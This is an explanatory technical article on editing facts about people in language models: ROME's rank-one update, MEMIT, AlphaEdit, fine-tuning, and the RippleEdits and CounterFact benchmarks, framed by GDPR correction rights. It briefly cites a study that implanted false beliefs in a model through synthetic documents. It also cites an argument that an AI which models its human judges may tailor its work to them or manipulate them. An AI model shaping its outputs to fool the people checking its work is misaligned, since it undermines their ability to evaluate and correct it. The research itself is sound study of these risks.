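# Editing Facts About a Person in Language Models: Ripple Effects and the Separability of Knowledge

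## Facts about people in language models, and what it would mean for them to be separable

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are gradually adjusted as the model trains on a vast body of writing. Much of that writing is about people, and a trained model can complete a sentence such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" without looking the answer up in a database. Training has stored the answer in the weights, along with grammar, geography and everything else the model can reproduce.

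Correcting a fact in a database means changing one cell, but correcting one in a language model means changing weights that may be used for many facts. Related facts that should change as a result often do not, and facts that should stay the same sometimes change. These side effects make it harder to correct a model, but they are also evidence about separability, which is how far one can change, remove or leave out some knowledge in a model without altering the rest.

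The question matters in practice because European law, through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets people demand that an organisation correct wrong data about them and, in some cases, delete it. CNIL, the French data protection authority, holds in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that these rights apply to the model itself as well as the training data, unless the model is anonymous, which large language models generally are not. In March 2025 the privacy group NOYB complained to Norway's authority because ChatGPT had produced a story in which a named Norwegian man had murdered two of his children. The complaint is now with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, according to Jansen in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) surveyed the legal and technical literature in *Models in the dark*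 and concluded that many of the GDPR's requirements still cannot technically be met. Enforcement has also been limited. The Cross-Border Data Forum counts one formal decision on ChatGPT by a European data protection authority, and that decision has since been annulled.

The other motive comes from AI safety. In the 2019 post *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant urged researchers to put more effort into AI systems that work without models of humans. Their main argument is that human models make an AI's work harder to check. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and people then judge the design. If the AI has a good model of what people approve of, the design's looking good is weaker evidence that it is good, because the AI may have tailored it to its judges. A psychological model of humans would also make manipulation easier. By "human models" they mean models of human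 preferences and cognition, which a system could have without any biographical facts, so the link to facts about individuals is loose. Still, their proposal requires some knowledge of humans to be separable from knowledge of the world, and they concede that this may be hard, since even abstract puzzles contain information about their designers.

### How a model holds a fact

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea, for instance, can become four of them: Piet, ro, Men, nea. Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer adds two things to each vector. Its attention block adds information from the vectors of earlier tokens. Its feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one vector at a time and adds what its own weights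 associate with that vector. Leaving aside some scaling steps, the vector x for token i after layer ℓ is

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where a is the contribution of attention and m that of the MLP. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next one.

Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so "Piet" cannot use information from "nea". As the last of the name's four tokens, "nea" is the only one whose vector can reflect the whole name. The vector of activations at the last token of a name is called the subject representation.

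Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined what this vector contains in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two models that are small by current standards. They converted it into vocabulary words, using the same step that a model applies after its last layer, and took the fifty highest-ranking words. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". In the upper-middle layers, close to half of the fifty words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off the early MLP blocks of GPT-2, ten consecutive layers at a time, cut that share by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention instead cut it by less than 30 per cent. The facts therefore come largely from the early MLP weights, and the model retrieves many of them at once. When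 the name opens the sentence, its vector cannot depend on the words that follow, so the model has no way to retrieve only the fact that the rest of the sentence will need.

The model selects the answer later, at the final token. Information about the relation (plays for, was born in) reaches that token, and attention there extracts the matching item from the subject representation. When Geva and colleagues blocked the final token from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60 per cent. In 68 per cent of the GPT-2 queries, at least one attention block ranked the right answer first in its contribution to the final token. The same word ranked around thousandth on average in the subject representation, so attention contributed substantially to selecting it.

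Later research still accepts the gathering point, which *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) treats as part of the canonical picture, but has complicated the rest. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) took 2,000 prompts for each of two eight-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. For each prompt, they looked for a set of layers that was enough to process the name and produce the answer, but no longer enough if they dropped any of them. These sets averaged about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen, often with gaps between the layers. For roughly four facts in five, they also found a different set, deeper in the network, that worked as well. They call the common view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". They cannot say whether a model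 uses the deeper routes in normal operation. Even if it doesn't, these routes would matter to anyone trying to delete a fact, because the model might still recall it through one route after another is disabled.

### Facts as triples

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Prince, sibling, Tyka Nelson) for the musician and his sister. This notation makes facts countable and edits easy to state, because an edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object.

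As Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) point out in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has no single right ending until someone supplies a year, since Real Madrid fits 2010 and Juventus fits 2020. They gave four open models pairs of prompts that differed only in the year, then moved the vector at the last token of the name from one prompt into the other. The prediction shifted towards the answer for the year the vector came from, while the answers for other years hardly changed. To test whether the vector carried only general information about the year, they estimated a common year component from other subjects, which reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The model thus builds the subject representation anew for each text rather than retrieving a fixed record, and most of what the year changed in it was specific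 to the subject.

### Editing, unlearning and never learning

Suppose a model has learned that Nora Velde, an invented engineer, was born in Ghent and works for a shipping firm in Rotterdam. Knowledge editing would change one triple, such as her employer from the shipping firm to a bank in Zurich, without retraining the whole model or removing Velde from it.

Unlearning is meant to remove specified knowledge from a trained model, ideally leaving the model as if it had never trained on the relevant texts. The target may be everything the model has learned about a person or only part of it. A real person might well want a phone number removed but a list of films kept. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) provides biographies of 1,000 fictional actors, with twenty facts each, so that researchers can test both full and partial removal.

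If a developer keeps Velde out of the training text, the model never learns about her and there is nothing to undo. Such a model is the natural standard for judging unlearning. Graßhoff and colleagues distinguish exact unlearning, which formally guarantees that the model behaves as though it had never been trained on the data, from approximate unlearning, which is much cheaper and suppresses the data's influence but may leave traces. Retraining from scratch on corrected data is the method most widely regarded as compliant with the GDPR, but it is so expensive that, in CNIL's view, a developer may in principle refuse a public figure's request for erasure.

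Even this standard is imprecise, because a model can fail to memorise facts in its training data and can infer facts that were not there. For example, a model that never saw any text about Nora Velde might still correctly guess from her surname that she speaks Dutch.

### Three levels of separation

If an edit changes Velde's employer to the Zurich bank, her city of work should become Zurich and her birthplace should remain Ghent. A ripple effect is any change that an edit to one fact causes or ought to cause in others. Propagation is a wanted ripple, such as the change to her city of work, and disturbance is an unwanted one, such as a change to her birthplace.

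*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the RippleEdits benchmark, uses "ripple effect" more narrowly, to mean the set of triples that a model must add, change or delete to match the world after an edit. The size of that set is the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France would be a severe edit, because the country of the Colosseum and the language of the Romans would also have to change. Giving Prince another sibling would require very few other changes.

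Disturbance can stop close to the edited fact or travel a long way from it, and the distance matters, because knowledge of a person could be separable at some levels and tangled at others:

- One fact from the person's other facts. This separation fails if Velde's birthplace moves to Zurich along with her job.
- One person from other people. It fails if her old colleagues in Rotterdam, whom nobody edited, also turn into employees of the bank.
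- Knowledge of individuals from general knowledge of the world. It fails if the model now puts Rotterdam in Switzerland, or if removing Velde and thousands of others leaves it worse at Dutch geography.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at another. If a model stored each person's facts tightly together and apart from everyone else's, deleting Velde would be easy, but changing only her employer would be hard. If a model instead sorted facts by relation, with everyone's employer in one place and everyone's birthplace in another, editing Velde's employer would leave her birthplace intact but could change other people's employers. The boundary between facts about individuals and facts about the world is blurry regardless of how a model stores them. The fact that Angela Merkel was chancellor, for example, is about both Merkel and Germany.

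### What a ripple can show

If an edit to Velde's employer also disturbs her birthplace, the most obvious explanation is that the two facts depend on some of the same weights. But every fact about Velde that a model reads from her name passes through the subject representation, so an edit that distorts this vector could also disturb all of them, even if each fact depended on distinct weights. It is hard to tell these two causes apart from the model's outputs alone.

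Even a clean edit seems to be weak evidence of where a fact was stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that success at one component does not show that the component was necessary, or even the best choice. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch studied a model with 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up its attention blocks). They optimised an edit to make its answers more truthful, changing only the 16 heads that seemed most closely tied to truthfulness. This worked about as well as adjusting the model across all its heads, but the same procedure on 16 randomly chosen heads often did too. When they tried 24 heads one at a time, five of them were each enough on their own. Truthfulness is a general trait of a model's answers, however, and may behave differently from a fact about one person.

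Missing propagation is even more ambiguous. Suppose the edited model names the Zurich bank as Velde's employer but still describes her as commuting to an office in Rotterdam. The model may store her employer and work city as separate associations, each learned from different sentences, so that changing one would not be expected to change the other. Or the edit may have been shallow, changing the answer to one kind of question and little else.

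There is good evidence that edits can be shallow. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. They then set tasks where the claim should make a difference, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. When they used AlphaEdit, a method that rewrites selected weights, the expected consequences mostly did not appear. When they instead trained the model on some 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a claim as true, the consequences often did appear, though less reliably for the most absurd claims. The starting model and the claims were the same, so the method explains the difference in results. However, the documents were based on descriptions that already spelled out some of each claim's implications, so part of this propagation may be memorisation.

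Successful propagation doesn't prove that facts are stored together either. A model could infer Velde's city in two steps, from her to the bank and from the bank to Zurich, using facts stored far apart.

Whatever explains the missing consequence, it concerns the facts of one person. Even if the model stores Velde's employer and her work city in separate weights, the weights that store her employer could also store the employers of a thousand other people and information about banks. To test whether facts about her are separable from facts about other people, one has to ask the edited model about those people. Questions about Rotterdam, shipping and banking that never mention her are needed to test whether facts about individuals are separable from facts about the world.

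## How one fact about a person is edited

The dominant approach to knowledge editing, called locate-then-edit, finds the layers that seem to store a fact, then rewrites some of their weights. Most such methods build on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME changes one fact at a time, in one layer, and its inventors meant it mainly as a tool for studying how models store knowledge. Suppose we use ROME to change the employer of Nora Velde, the invented engineer, from the shipping firm in Rotterdam to the bank in Zurich.

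### Choosing a layer

Meng and colleagues chose the layer with an experiment called causal tracing. They used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, and 1,000 factual sentences that it could complete correctly. They ran each sentence once unchanged, then again with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens to obscure who or what the sentence was about. The average probability of the right answer fell from 27 to 8.5 per cent. In a third run they kept the noise but restored a single vector, at one token and one layer, to its value from the first run. If the right answer became likely again, that vector must have carried information that helped produce it.

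Vectors at the end of the sentence mattered, as expected, and so did those at the subject's last token in the middle layers. Restoring the vector at that token in layer 15 recovered an average of 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost. Most of this effect ran through the MLP blocks and was strongest around layer 18, so ROME edits GPT-2 XL there. Exceptions included a sentence about where Madame de Montesson died, for which the model seemed to rely mainly on the word "Madame".

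The same procedure gives layer 6 as the default for GPT-J, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. But Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) note in *The Anatomy of an Edit* that tracing is a poor guide to where an edit will work best.

### Finding the key and the value

An MLP block contains two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple non-linear step, turns the incoming vector into another vector, the key k. The second, W, multiplies the key to produce the value, v = Wk, which the block adds to the token's vector. One can therefore think of W as a memory that maps keys to values, and ROME edits a fact by changing W so that one key produces a different value.

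To get Velde's key, ROME runs the model on short texts that end in her name and takes the key at the name's last token. Words before a name affect its vector, so ROME averages the key over about 20 random openings. When Meng and colleagues left out the openings, ROME's overall test score dropped from 89.2 to 86.1.

The value has to make the model name the bank. At this stage ROME leaves the weights alone and searches for a vector z that has this effect when it replaces the block's output at the last token of the name. The search uses gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges z in whatever direction most reduces a loss:

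L(z) = −log P(bank | "Nora Velde works for", z) + D(z)

The first term shrinks as the bank becomes a more likely ending. The second guards against what Meng and colleagues call essence drift, in which an edit changes what kind of thing the subject is. It measures how far z shifts the model's predictions for the words after "Nora Velde is a". If the unedited model would continue with "mechanical engineer", the edited one should too.

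This guard covers only one sentence opening, which tends to bring out a person's profession or nationality, and the loss has no term for Velde's birthplace, languages or family. The guard also sometimes fails. After ROME had assigned the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL wrote that the company had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

### Writing the pair into the weights

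ROME now has a key k∗ and a value v∗. It must change W so that k∗ returns v∗, while other keys go on returning their old values. In general no matrix can do both perfectly, so ROME insists on the new association and, among the matrices that satisfy it, picks the one with the smallest total squared error on the old ones. This problem has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

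- W is the old matrix and W′ the new one.
- v∗ − Wk∗ is the change that the edit needs, the new value minus the one that W currently returns.
- C is the covariance of keys (strictly, the uncentred covariance), which records the directions in which keys are usually large. ROME estimates it from 100,000 keys for Wikipedia tokens of every kind, ordinary words as well as names.
- C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. Multiplying k∗ by it shrinks the parts of the key that are common in ordinary text, so the unusual parts count for more.
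- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a whole matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another. Mathematicians say that such a matrix has rank one, hence the method's name.
- The denominator is a single number. It scales the change so that W′k∗ equals v∗ exactly.

For GPT-2 XL, the whole edit takes about two seconds on one graphics processor.

### How much of the edit reaches other people

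The model uses W′ for every token it reads, so the edit can affect names other than Velde's. For a token with key k, the block's output changes by

(W′ − W)k = (v∗ − Wk∗) × (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

This is the change intended for Velde, multiplied by a number that depends on how similar the two keys are. It is easiest to see how large that number can be by first leaving out the protection. With C set to the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged, the number is

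(k·k∗) / (k∗·k∗)

where the dot means multiplying matching components and adding up the results.

Real keys have thousands of components, but two are enough for an example. Let Velde's key k∗ be (2, 1) and a colleague's key k be (2, −1). The first component stands for something most names have in common, and the second for something that distinguishes these two. Then k·k∗ = 4 − 1 = 3 and k∗·k∗ = 4 + 1 = 5, so the colleague's value changes by 60 per cent as much as Velde's. If the edit adds 10 to a component of Velde's value, it adds 6 to the same component of the colleague's. Because the two keys are equally long, 0.6 is also their cosine, the usual measure of how closely two vectors point the same way. A longer key with the same cosine would produce a proportionally larger change. Whether the model also places the colleague at the bank depends on how firmly it associates him with the shipping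 firm.

Restoring the covariance C changes this result. Suppose that keys in ordinary text are typically twice as large in the first component as in the second. C records squares, so it has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and C⁻¹k∗ = (0.5, 1). The colleague's share of the edit becomes (1 − 1)/(1 + 1) = 0, because the edit now gives more weight to the component that distinguishes Velde from him. With 2 and 1 on the diagonal, his share would have been a third. C summarises 100,000 tokens of all kinds, so it limits the average damage but doesn't guarantee protection for a particular colleague.

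In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) give ROME's formula without C and say that the method has no explicit mechanism for preserving other facts. That is true of the simplified formula but not of the original.

There is some evidence that real edits leak this way. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fraction to measure how exposed one key is to an edit at another. Across five editing methods on GPT-J, facts that should have stayed the same changed more often when their keys were close to the edited one. This is only a correlation, since the study did not control how close the keys were. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) attributes part of the problem to components that the keys of many names share, such as whatever marks a word as a proper noun.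 It identifies these components from the keys of 10,000 entities and removes them from k∗ before editing. Together with a similar restriction on the value, this preserved unedited knowledge much better than AlphaEdit did.

### How much reaches the same person's other facts

For Velde herself, k equals k∗, so the fraction is 1 whatever C is. And because later words cannot affect her key, it is the same for every question that opens with her name. W′ therefore returns the same new value for "Nora Velde works for" and "Nora Velde was born in". The edit was about her employer, yet a question about her birthplace meets the full change. (Because k∗ is an average over random openings, a particular sentence may receive slightly more or less than all of it.)

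If the relation comes before the name, as in "The employer of Nora Velde is", the key can reflect the relation. But ROME averages the key over different openings so that the edit takes effect whatever comes before the name. This should make the edit also affect "The birthplace of Nora Velde is".

Still, the edit need not alter her birthplace, because attention later extracts only the item relevant to the relation. An ideal v∗ would change only what attention extracts for "works for" and leave the rest of Velde's vector nearly unchanged. ROME's search may or may not find such a value, and its only check on her other facts is the guard on "Nora Velde is a". The covariance can't protect those facts, because it only distinguishes between keys.

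### Many edits at once

ROME performs poorly on long lists of corrections. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, a method for inserting thousands of facts at once. MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds a target vector for the last token of the name after layer 8, chosen so that the model gives the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between the current vector and the target, layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the vectors after editing each layer because the edit changes the inputs to the next.

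Within a layer, the change to the weights is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ contains the keys of all the new facts side by side and R the changes they need. C₀ is the covariance of ordinary keys multiplied by a weight, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old associations count against the new ones. Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't force each new fact to hold exactly, so it can give up a little accuracy on the edits to spare other knowledge. Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J, and the model then answered 96.7 per cent of the corresponding questions correctly. When they used ROME to insert the same facts one after another, it answered 21 per cent.

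Spreading the change over layers does not protect Velde's other facts. In each of the six layers, the key still comes from the last token of her name, so it is the same for every question that begins with her name.

### Protecting a sample of keys

In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) replaced MEMIT's compromise with a stricter rule. They sample 100,000 pieces of knowledge from Wikipedia to preserve, compute the keys, and look for directions in which those keys have almost no extent. The edit may respond only to these directions. If P is the matrix that projects a vector onto them, then Pk₀ = 0 for every preserved key k₀, and so

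(W + ΔP)k₀ = Wk₀

The output for k₀ stays the same however large the edit is. An extra term in the method's objective discourages each new batch of edits from undoing earlier ones.

In the example with two components, suppose AlphaEdit protects the colleague's key, (2, −1). The only direction left for the edit is (1, 2), because its dot product with the colleague's key is zero. Velde's key, (2, 1), has a dot product of 4 with that direction, so AlphaEdit can still write in her new employer without changing the colleague's value.

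Now suppose AlphaEdit tries to protect Velde's birthplace in the same way. For a question that opens with her name, the key to protect is (2, 1), which is also the key to edit. The only permitted direction would be (1, −2), whose dot product with her key is zero, so AlphaEdit could no longer change her employer at all. A broad sample can cover many facts about distant subjects because their keys differ from hers. But Velde's own facts share a key, so a rule about keys must either expose all of them to the edit or protect them all.

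Fang and colleagues describe the key as encoding both the subject and the relation, which would allow a finer choice, but the key can't encode a relation that the model hasn't yet processed. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, also argue that constraints sampled from general text are too coarse for this purpose. They compared four methods, including AlphaEdit, on 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. Unrelated facts about the edited subject were more vulnerable than facts about other subjects, so their method, DiKE, is designed to divide the subject representation itself.

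Even for other subjects, AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the facts in its sample, and only approximately, because those facts still overlap slightly with the directions in which it allows changes. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and then asked about similar subjects they had not edited. The share of questions on which the model preferred the right answer fell from 89 to 68 per cent. MEMIT did much worse, lowering it to 52 per cent.

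Suresh and Hariharan reproduced these results at 2,000 edits. After 5,000, all four models they tested preferred the new answer to the old one only about half the time, no better than chance. GPT-J returned to 98 per cent after 10,000 edits, but they could not establish whether this was a real recovery. On Phi-3 and Gemma-2, two newer model families, AlphaEdit largely failed even at 2,000 edits. They suspect that AlphaEdit relies on details of the MLP block that these families changed, such as an extra normalisation step after the block in Gemma-2.

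### Fine-tuning, MEND and in-context editing

Plain fine-tuning continues the model's ordinary training on the new sentence, "Nora Velde works for the bank", until "the bank" is a likely enough completion. It doesn't search for a key or a value. When Meng and colleagues compared fine-tuning with ROME, they restricted the training to the same type of matrix, W, in a single layer.

Each fine-tuning step changes a weight matrix by a sum of rank-one changes, one for every token the model reads. The changes for "works" and "for" respond to keys that occur in sentences about anyone's job. This may be one reason a fine-tuned model so often gives the new answer for other people too. Constrained fine-tuning, which keeps every weight within a small distance of its old value, does less harm to other people's facts, but the edit often fails when the question is reworded.

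MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) trains a second, much smaller network to improve on these steps. The gradient, which is the change that fine-tuning would make to a weight matrix, can be broken down into pairs of vectors. The small network transforms these vectors, and multiplying them out again gives the change that MEND makes to weights in the last few layers. Training the small network takes hours or days, but each edit afterwards takes about a tenth of a second. How well MEND spares other facts depends on what the small network learned from its training examples, because MEND has no formula for protecting them.

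In-context editing states the new fact in the prompt, before the question, and leaves the weights unchanged. The edit therefore can't alter other facts stored in the weights, and deleting the sentence undoes it. But the correction lasts only as long as the prompt includes it, and the weights still store the old employer. If a person's right to correction applies to the model itself, as CNIL holds, an in-context edit would not satisfy it.

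In-context edits can also change unrelated answers. Cao and colleagues tested an in-context method called IKE with 120 edits on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. It produced the new answer almost every time, but preserved unrelated answers in only 17 per cent of cases on GPT-2 XL and 34 per cent on Llama 2 7B. ROME preserved them in 86 and 91 per cent of cases, respectively. IKE probably did worse because the models copied the new object from the prompt even when the question was about someone else. Both models are small and old, and newer ones may be much better at recognising who a statement in the prompt is about.

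### What the standard tests check

Most of these scores come from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME. Each record asks for a false fact, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Since the unedited model usually considers the false answer unlikely, a success is hard to put down to something it already knew. If Velde were in the set, her record would lead to three main tests:

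- Efficacy: after "Nora Velde works for", is the bank more probable than the shipping firm?
- Paraphrase: is the bank still more probable in two rewordings, such as "Nora Velde's employer is"?
- Neighbourhood: in ten prompts about other people who really do work for the shipping firm, is the firm still more probable than the bank?

The neighbours all share the subject's old object. Meng and colleagues chose them because their vectors should be close to the subject's, which makes them especially vulnerable to leakage. An older test set, zsRE, asks about a random unrelated fact instead and barely registers damage. On GPT-2 XL every method scored between 23 and 25 per cent on that question, and so did the unedited model. CounterFact separates the methods much more clearly, as these results from Meng and colleagues for 7,500 records on the same model show:

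| Method | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Neighbourhood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The version of MEND trained on CounterFact shows why efficacy and paraphrase scores are not enough to judge an edit. It scored almost perfectly on both, but the edited model also preferred the new answer for nearly all the neighbours. When standard MEND was used to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also described the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist, while ROME did not change Millikan's field.

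All three tests compare the probabilities of only two answers, so an edit can pass even if the model would actually say something else, or nothing intelligible. CounterFact has separate measures for the text that a model writes after an edit, and Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce AlphaEdit's results on these measures. AlphaEdit's efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores matched the published ones, but the edited models produced incoherent text. They could not determine whether the edits or the published code caused the incoherence.

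The tests also leave out most of the facts that an edit might affect. The neighbourhood prompts cover people who had the same employer as Velde, but not people who work elsewhere, and no prompt covers her own birthplace or family. Before ROME edited GPT-2 XL so that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model wrote that he often collaborated with his wife, Marie Curie. Afterwards, it named the physician Joseph Lister instead. None of the three tests would catch this change. The consistency measure might even give the new text a higher score, since it compares the model's text with Wikipedia articles about subjects that really have the new property.

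The tests also don't cover consequences of the edit, such as the city where Velde now works. An editing method could score 100 per cent on all three and still change the model's answer for her birthplace to Zurich while leaving its answer for her office as Rotterdam.

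## Facts that should change after an edit and do not

Changing Nora Velde's employer from the shipping firm to the bank should also change other answers about her, such as the city she works in. Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits to test these consequences. It has an average of 19 to 27 questions per edit, depending on the type of fact. Some of the answers should change and others should stay the same. All the questions concern facts within two steps of the edited subject or object, so a model could answer every one correctly even if the edit had damaged more distant facts. For example, RippleEdits would not detect an edit to the capital of France that wrongly changed the model's answer about the population of Poland.

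### Six kinds of question about one edit

The running example gives the musician Prince a false brother, Nicholas Carminowe, in addition to his real sister, Tyka Nelson. Six kinds of question follow:

- **Logical generalization.** Some relations obey rules. Being a sibling is mutual, so the model should now name Prince as a sibling of Carminowe.
- **Compositionality I.** The model has to combine the new fact with something it knows about the new object. The professions of Prince's siblings should now include Carminowe's.
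- **Compositionality II.** The model has to reach the new fact from another starting point. Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so Carminowe should now be a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records.
- **Subject aliasing.** Prince Roger Nelson is the same man as Prince and should have the same new brother.
- **Preservation.** Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sister.
- **Relation specificity.** Prince's mother should stay the same.

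Preservation and relation specificity measure disturbance, while the other four measure propagation. A question about the city of Velde's employer would test Compositionality I. If she had designed a well-known crane, a question about the employer of the crane's designer would test Compositionality II.

### Where the questions come from

The facts come from Wikidata, a public database of triples. Cohen and colleagues chose 54 relations, wrote a sentence template for each by hand, and listed which other relations depend on it and by what rule. A program then produced the edits and the questions. There are three subsets:

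- 2,000 recent facts, which Wikidata's editors added or changed in the 250 days after July 2022. The models had presumably not seen them, so these edits insert something new that is also true.
- 1,000 random facts, with subjects from ten bands of popularity.
- 1,000 popular facts, whose subjects had one of the 1,000 most viewed Wikipedia pages in at least one month between 2020 and 2022.

These add up to 4,000 edits, although the abstract gives 5,000. Cao and colleagues used the popular subset in 2026 and counted 885 edits in it.

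The random and popular edits introduce false facts. The program replaces the true object with one from another triple that has the same relation, so it might replace a person's spouse with somebody else's. One edit makes Bill Gates the husband of Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, an Italian noblewoman who lived centuries before him.

Two filters decide what counts towards the score. An edit counts only if the model gives the new answer when asked for the edited fact directly. A question counts only if the model already knew the facts behind it. For example, a question about the profession of Prince's new brother, Carminowe, is dropped if the model never knew what Carminowe did. The filters prevent gaps in a model's knowledge from being counted as failures to update related facts, but they also mean that each combination of model and method is tested on a slightly different set of edits and questions.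 For LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, an average of 784 of the 1,000 popular edits were kept, with 87 per cent of their questions. Of the 2,000 recent edits, only 847 were kept, with 44 per cent of their questions.

### How much propagated

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, LLaMA and GPT-NeoX, which range from 1.5 to 20 billion weights, and ran MEMIT and MEND on the smaller ones. They compared these with a very simple form of in-context editing, which puts one sentence before the question, along the lines of "Imagine that Nicholas Carminowe would have been the sibling of Prince". The results for LLaMA show the pattern well. They give the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly:

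| Question type | ROME, recent | In-context, recent | ROME, random | In-context, random | ROME, popular | In-context, popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 16.7 | 59.6 | 54.3 | 71.1 | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Compositionality I | 47.8 | 74.8 | 35.5 | 73.8 | 37.4 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II | 50.0 | 85.0 | 49.5 | 80.3 | 16.2 | 67.6 |
| Subject aliasing | 93.6 | 100 | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
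| Preservation | 97.6 | 99.5 | 17.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 59.3 | 77.9 | 38.9 | 69.6 | 20.6 | 78.0 |
| Average | 60.8 | 82.8 | 48.7 | 82.5 | 49.4 | 81.3 |

Across all models, Cohen and colleagues report averages of 38 to 66 per cent for the weight-editing methods, although ROME reached 71 per cent on GPT-NeoX with recent facts. These averages make the methods look better than they are. ROME averaged 49.4 per cent on LLaMA with popular subjects, but about two thirds of that came from perfect scores on aliases and preservation. It averaged 24 per cent on the other four types of question.

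No score on aliases was below 86.8 per cent, but scores on logical generalization varied far more. When ROME edited GPT-J, the model answered 53.8 per cent of the logical generalization questions correctly for random subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that edits to famous people are harder to carry through because so many facts are connected to them. A popular subject appears in 115 Wikidata triples on average, and a random one in 13. But the mix of relations also differs between the subsets, so fame may not explain the whole gap.

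No weight-editing method scored highest on every test. On GPT-2 XL, MEND beat ROME at logical generalization by 39 per cent to 27, but it scored only 17 and 14 per cent on the two kinds of composition, where ROME scored about 38 per cent on both. Among models ranging from 345 million to 20 billion parameters, larger ones did better after a ROME edit.

In-context editing beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA, averaged over the three subsets, and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX, which is probably the study's most informative result. The model was the same and the questions were nearly the same, so LLaMA could work out many of these consequences when the new fact was in its prompt. It mostly could not do this when ROME wrote the same fact into its weights. Model size mattered less here, since LLaMA did about as well as GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

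Failed questions mostly got a new answer rather than the one the model gave before the edit. For each of three models, Cohen and colleagues sorted by hand 200 failures after a ROME edit and 200 after an in-context one. In at least 68 per cent of every sample, the answer had become evasive ("unknown", "a mystery") or wrong in some new way. For ROME on LLaMA, 20.5 per cent of the failures kept the old answer, 45 per cent were evasive and 34.5 per cent were wrong or unrelated. An edit can evidently change an old answer without producing the right one. The figures may exaggerate this, however, because the old answer to a relation specificity question is the correct one, so any failures of that type in the samples could not have counted as unchanged.

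### Longer chains

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested only composition, but over chains of two, three or four facts. They drew the chains from Wikidata, using 37 common relations and well-known entities, and kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact separately. ChatGPT wrote three versions of the question for each chain, and a model passed if it answered any of them correctly.

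In an example that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, one edit makes the music manager Lou Pearlman a citizen of India and another moves India's capital from New Delhi to Taloga. The model has to name the capital of Pearlman's country, which is Washington before the edits and should be Taloga afterwards.

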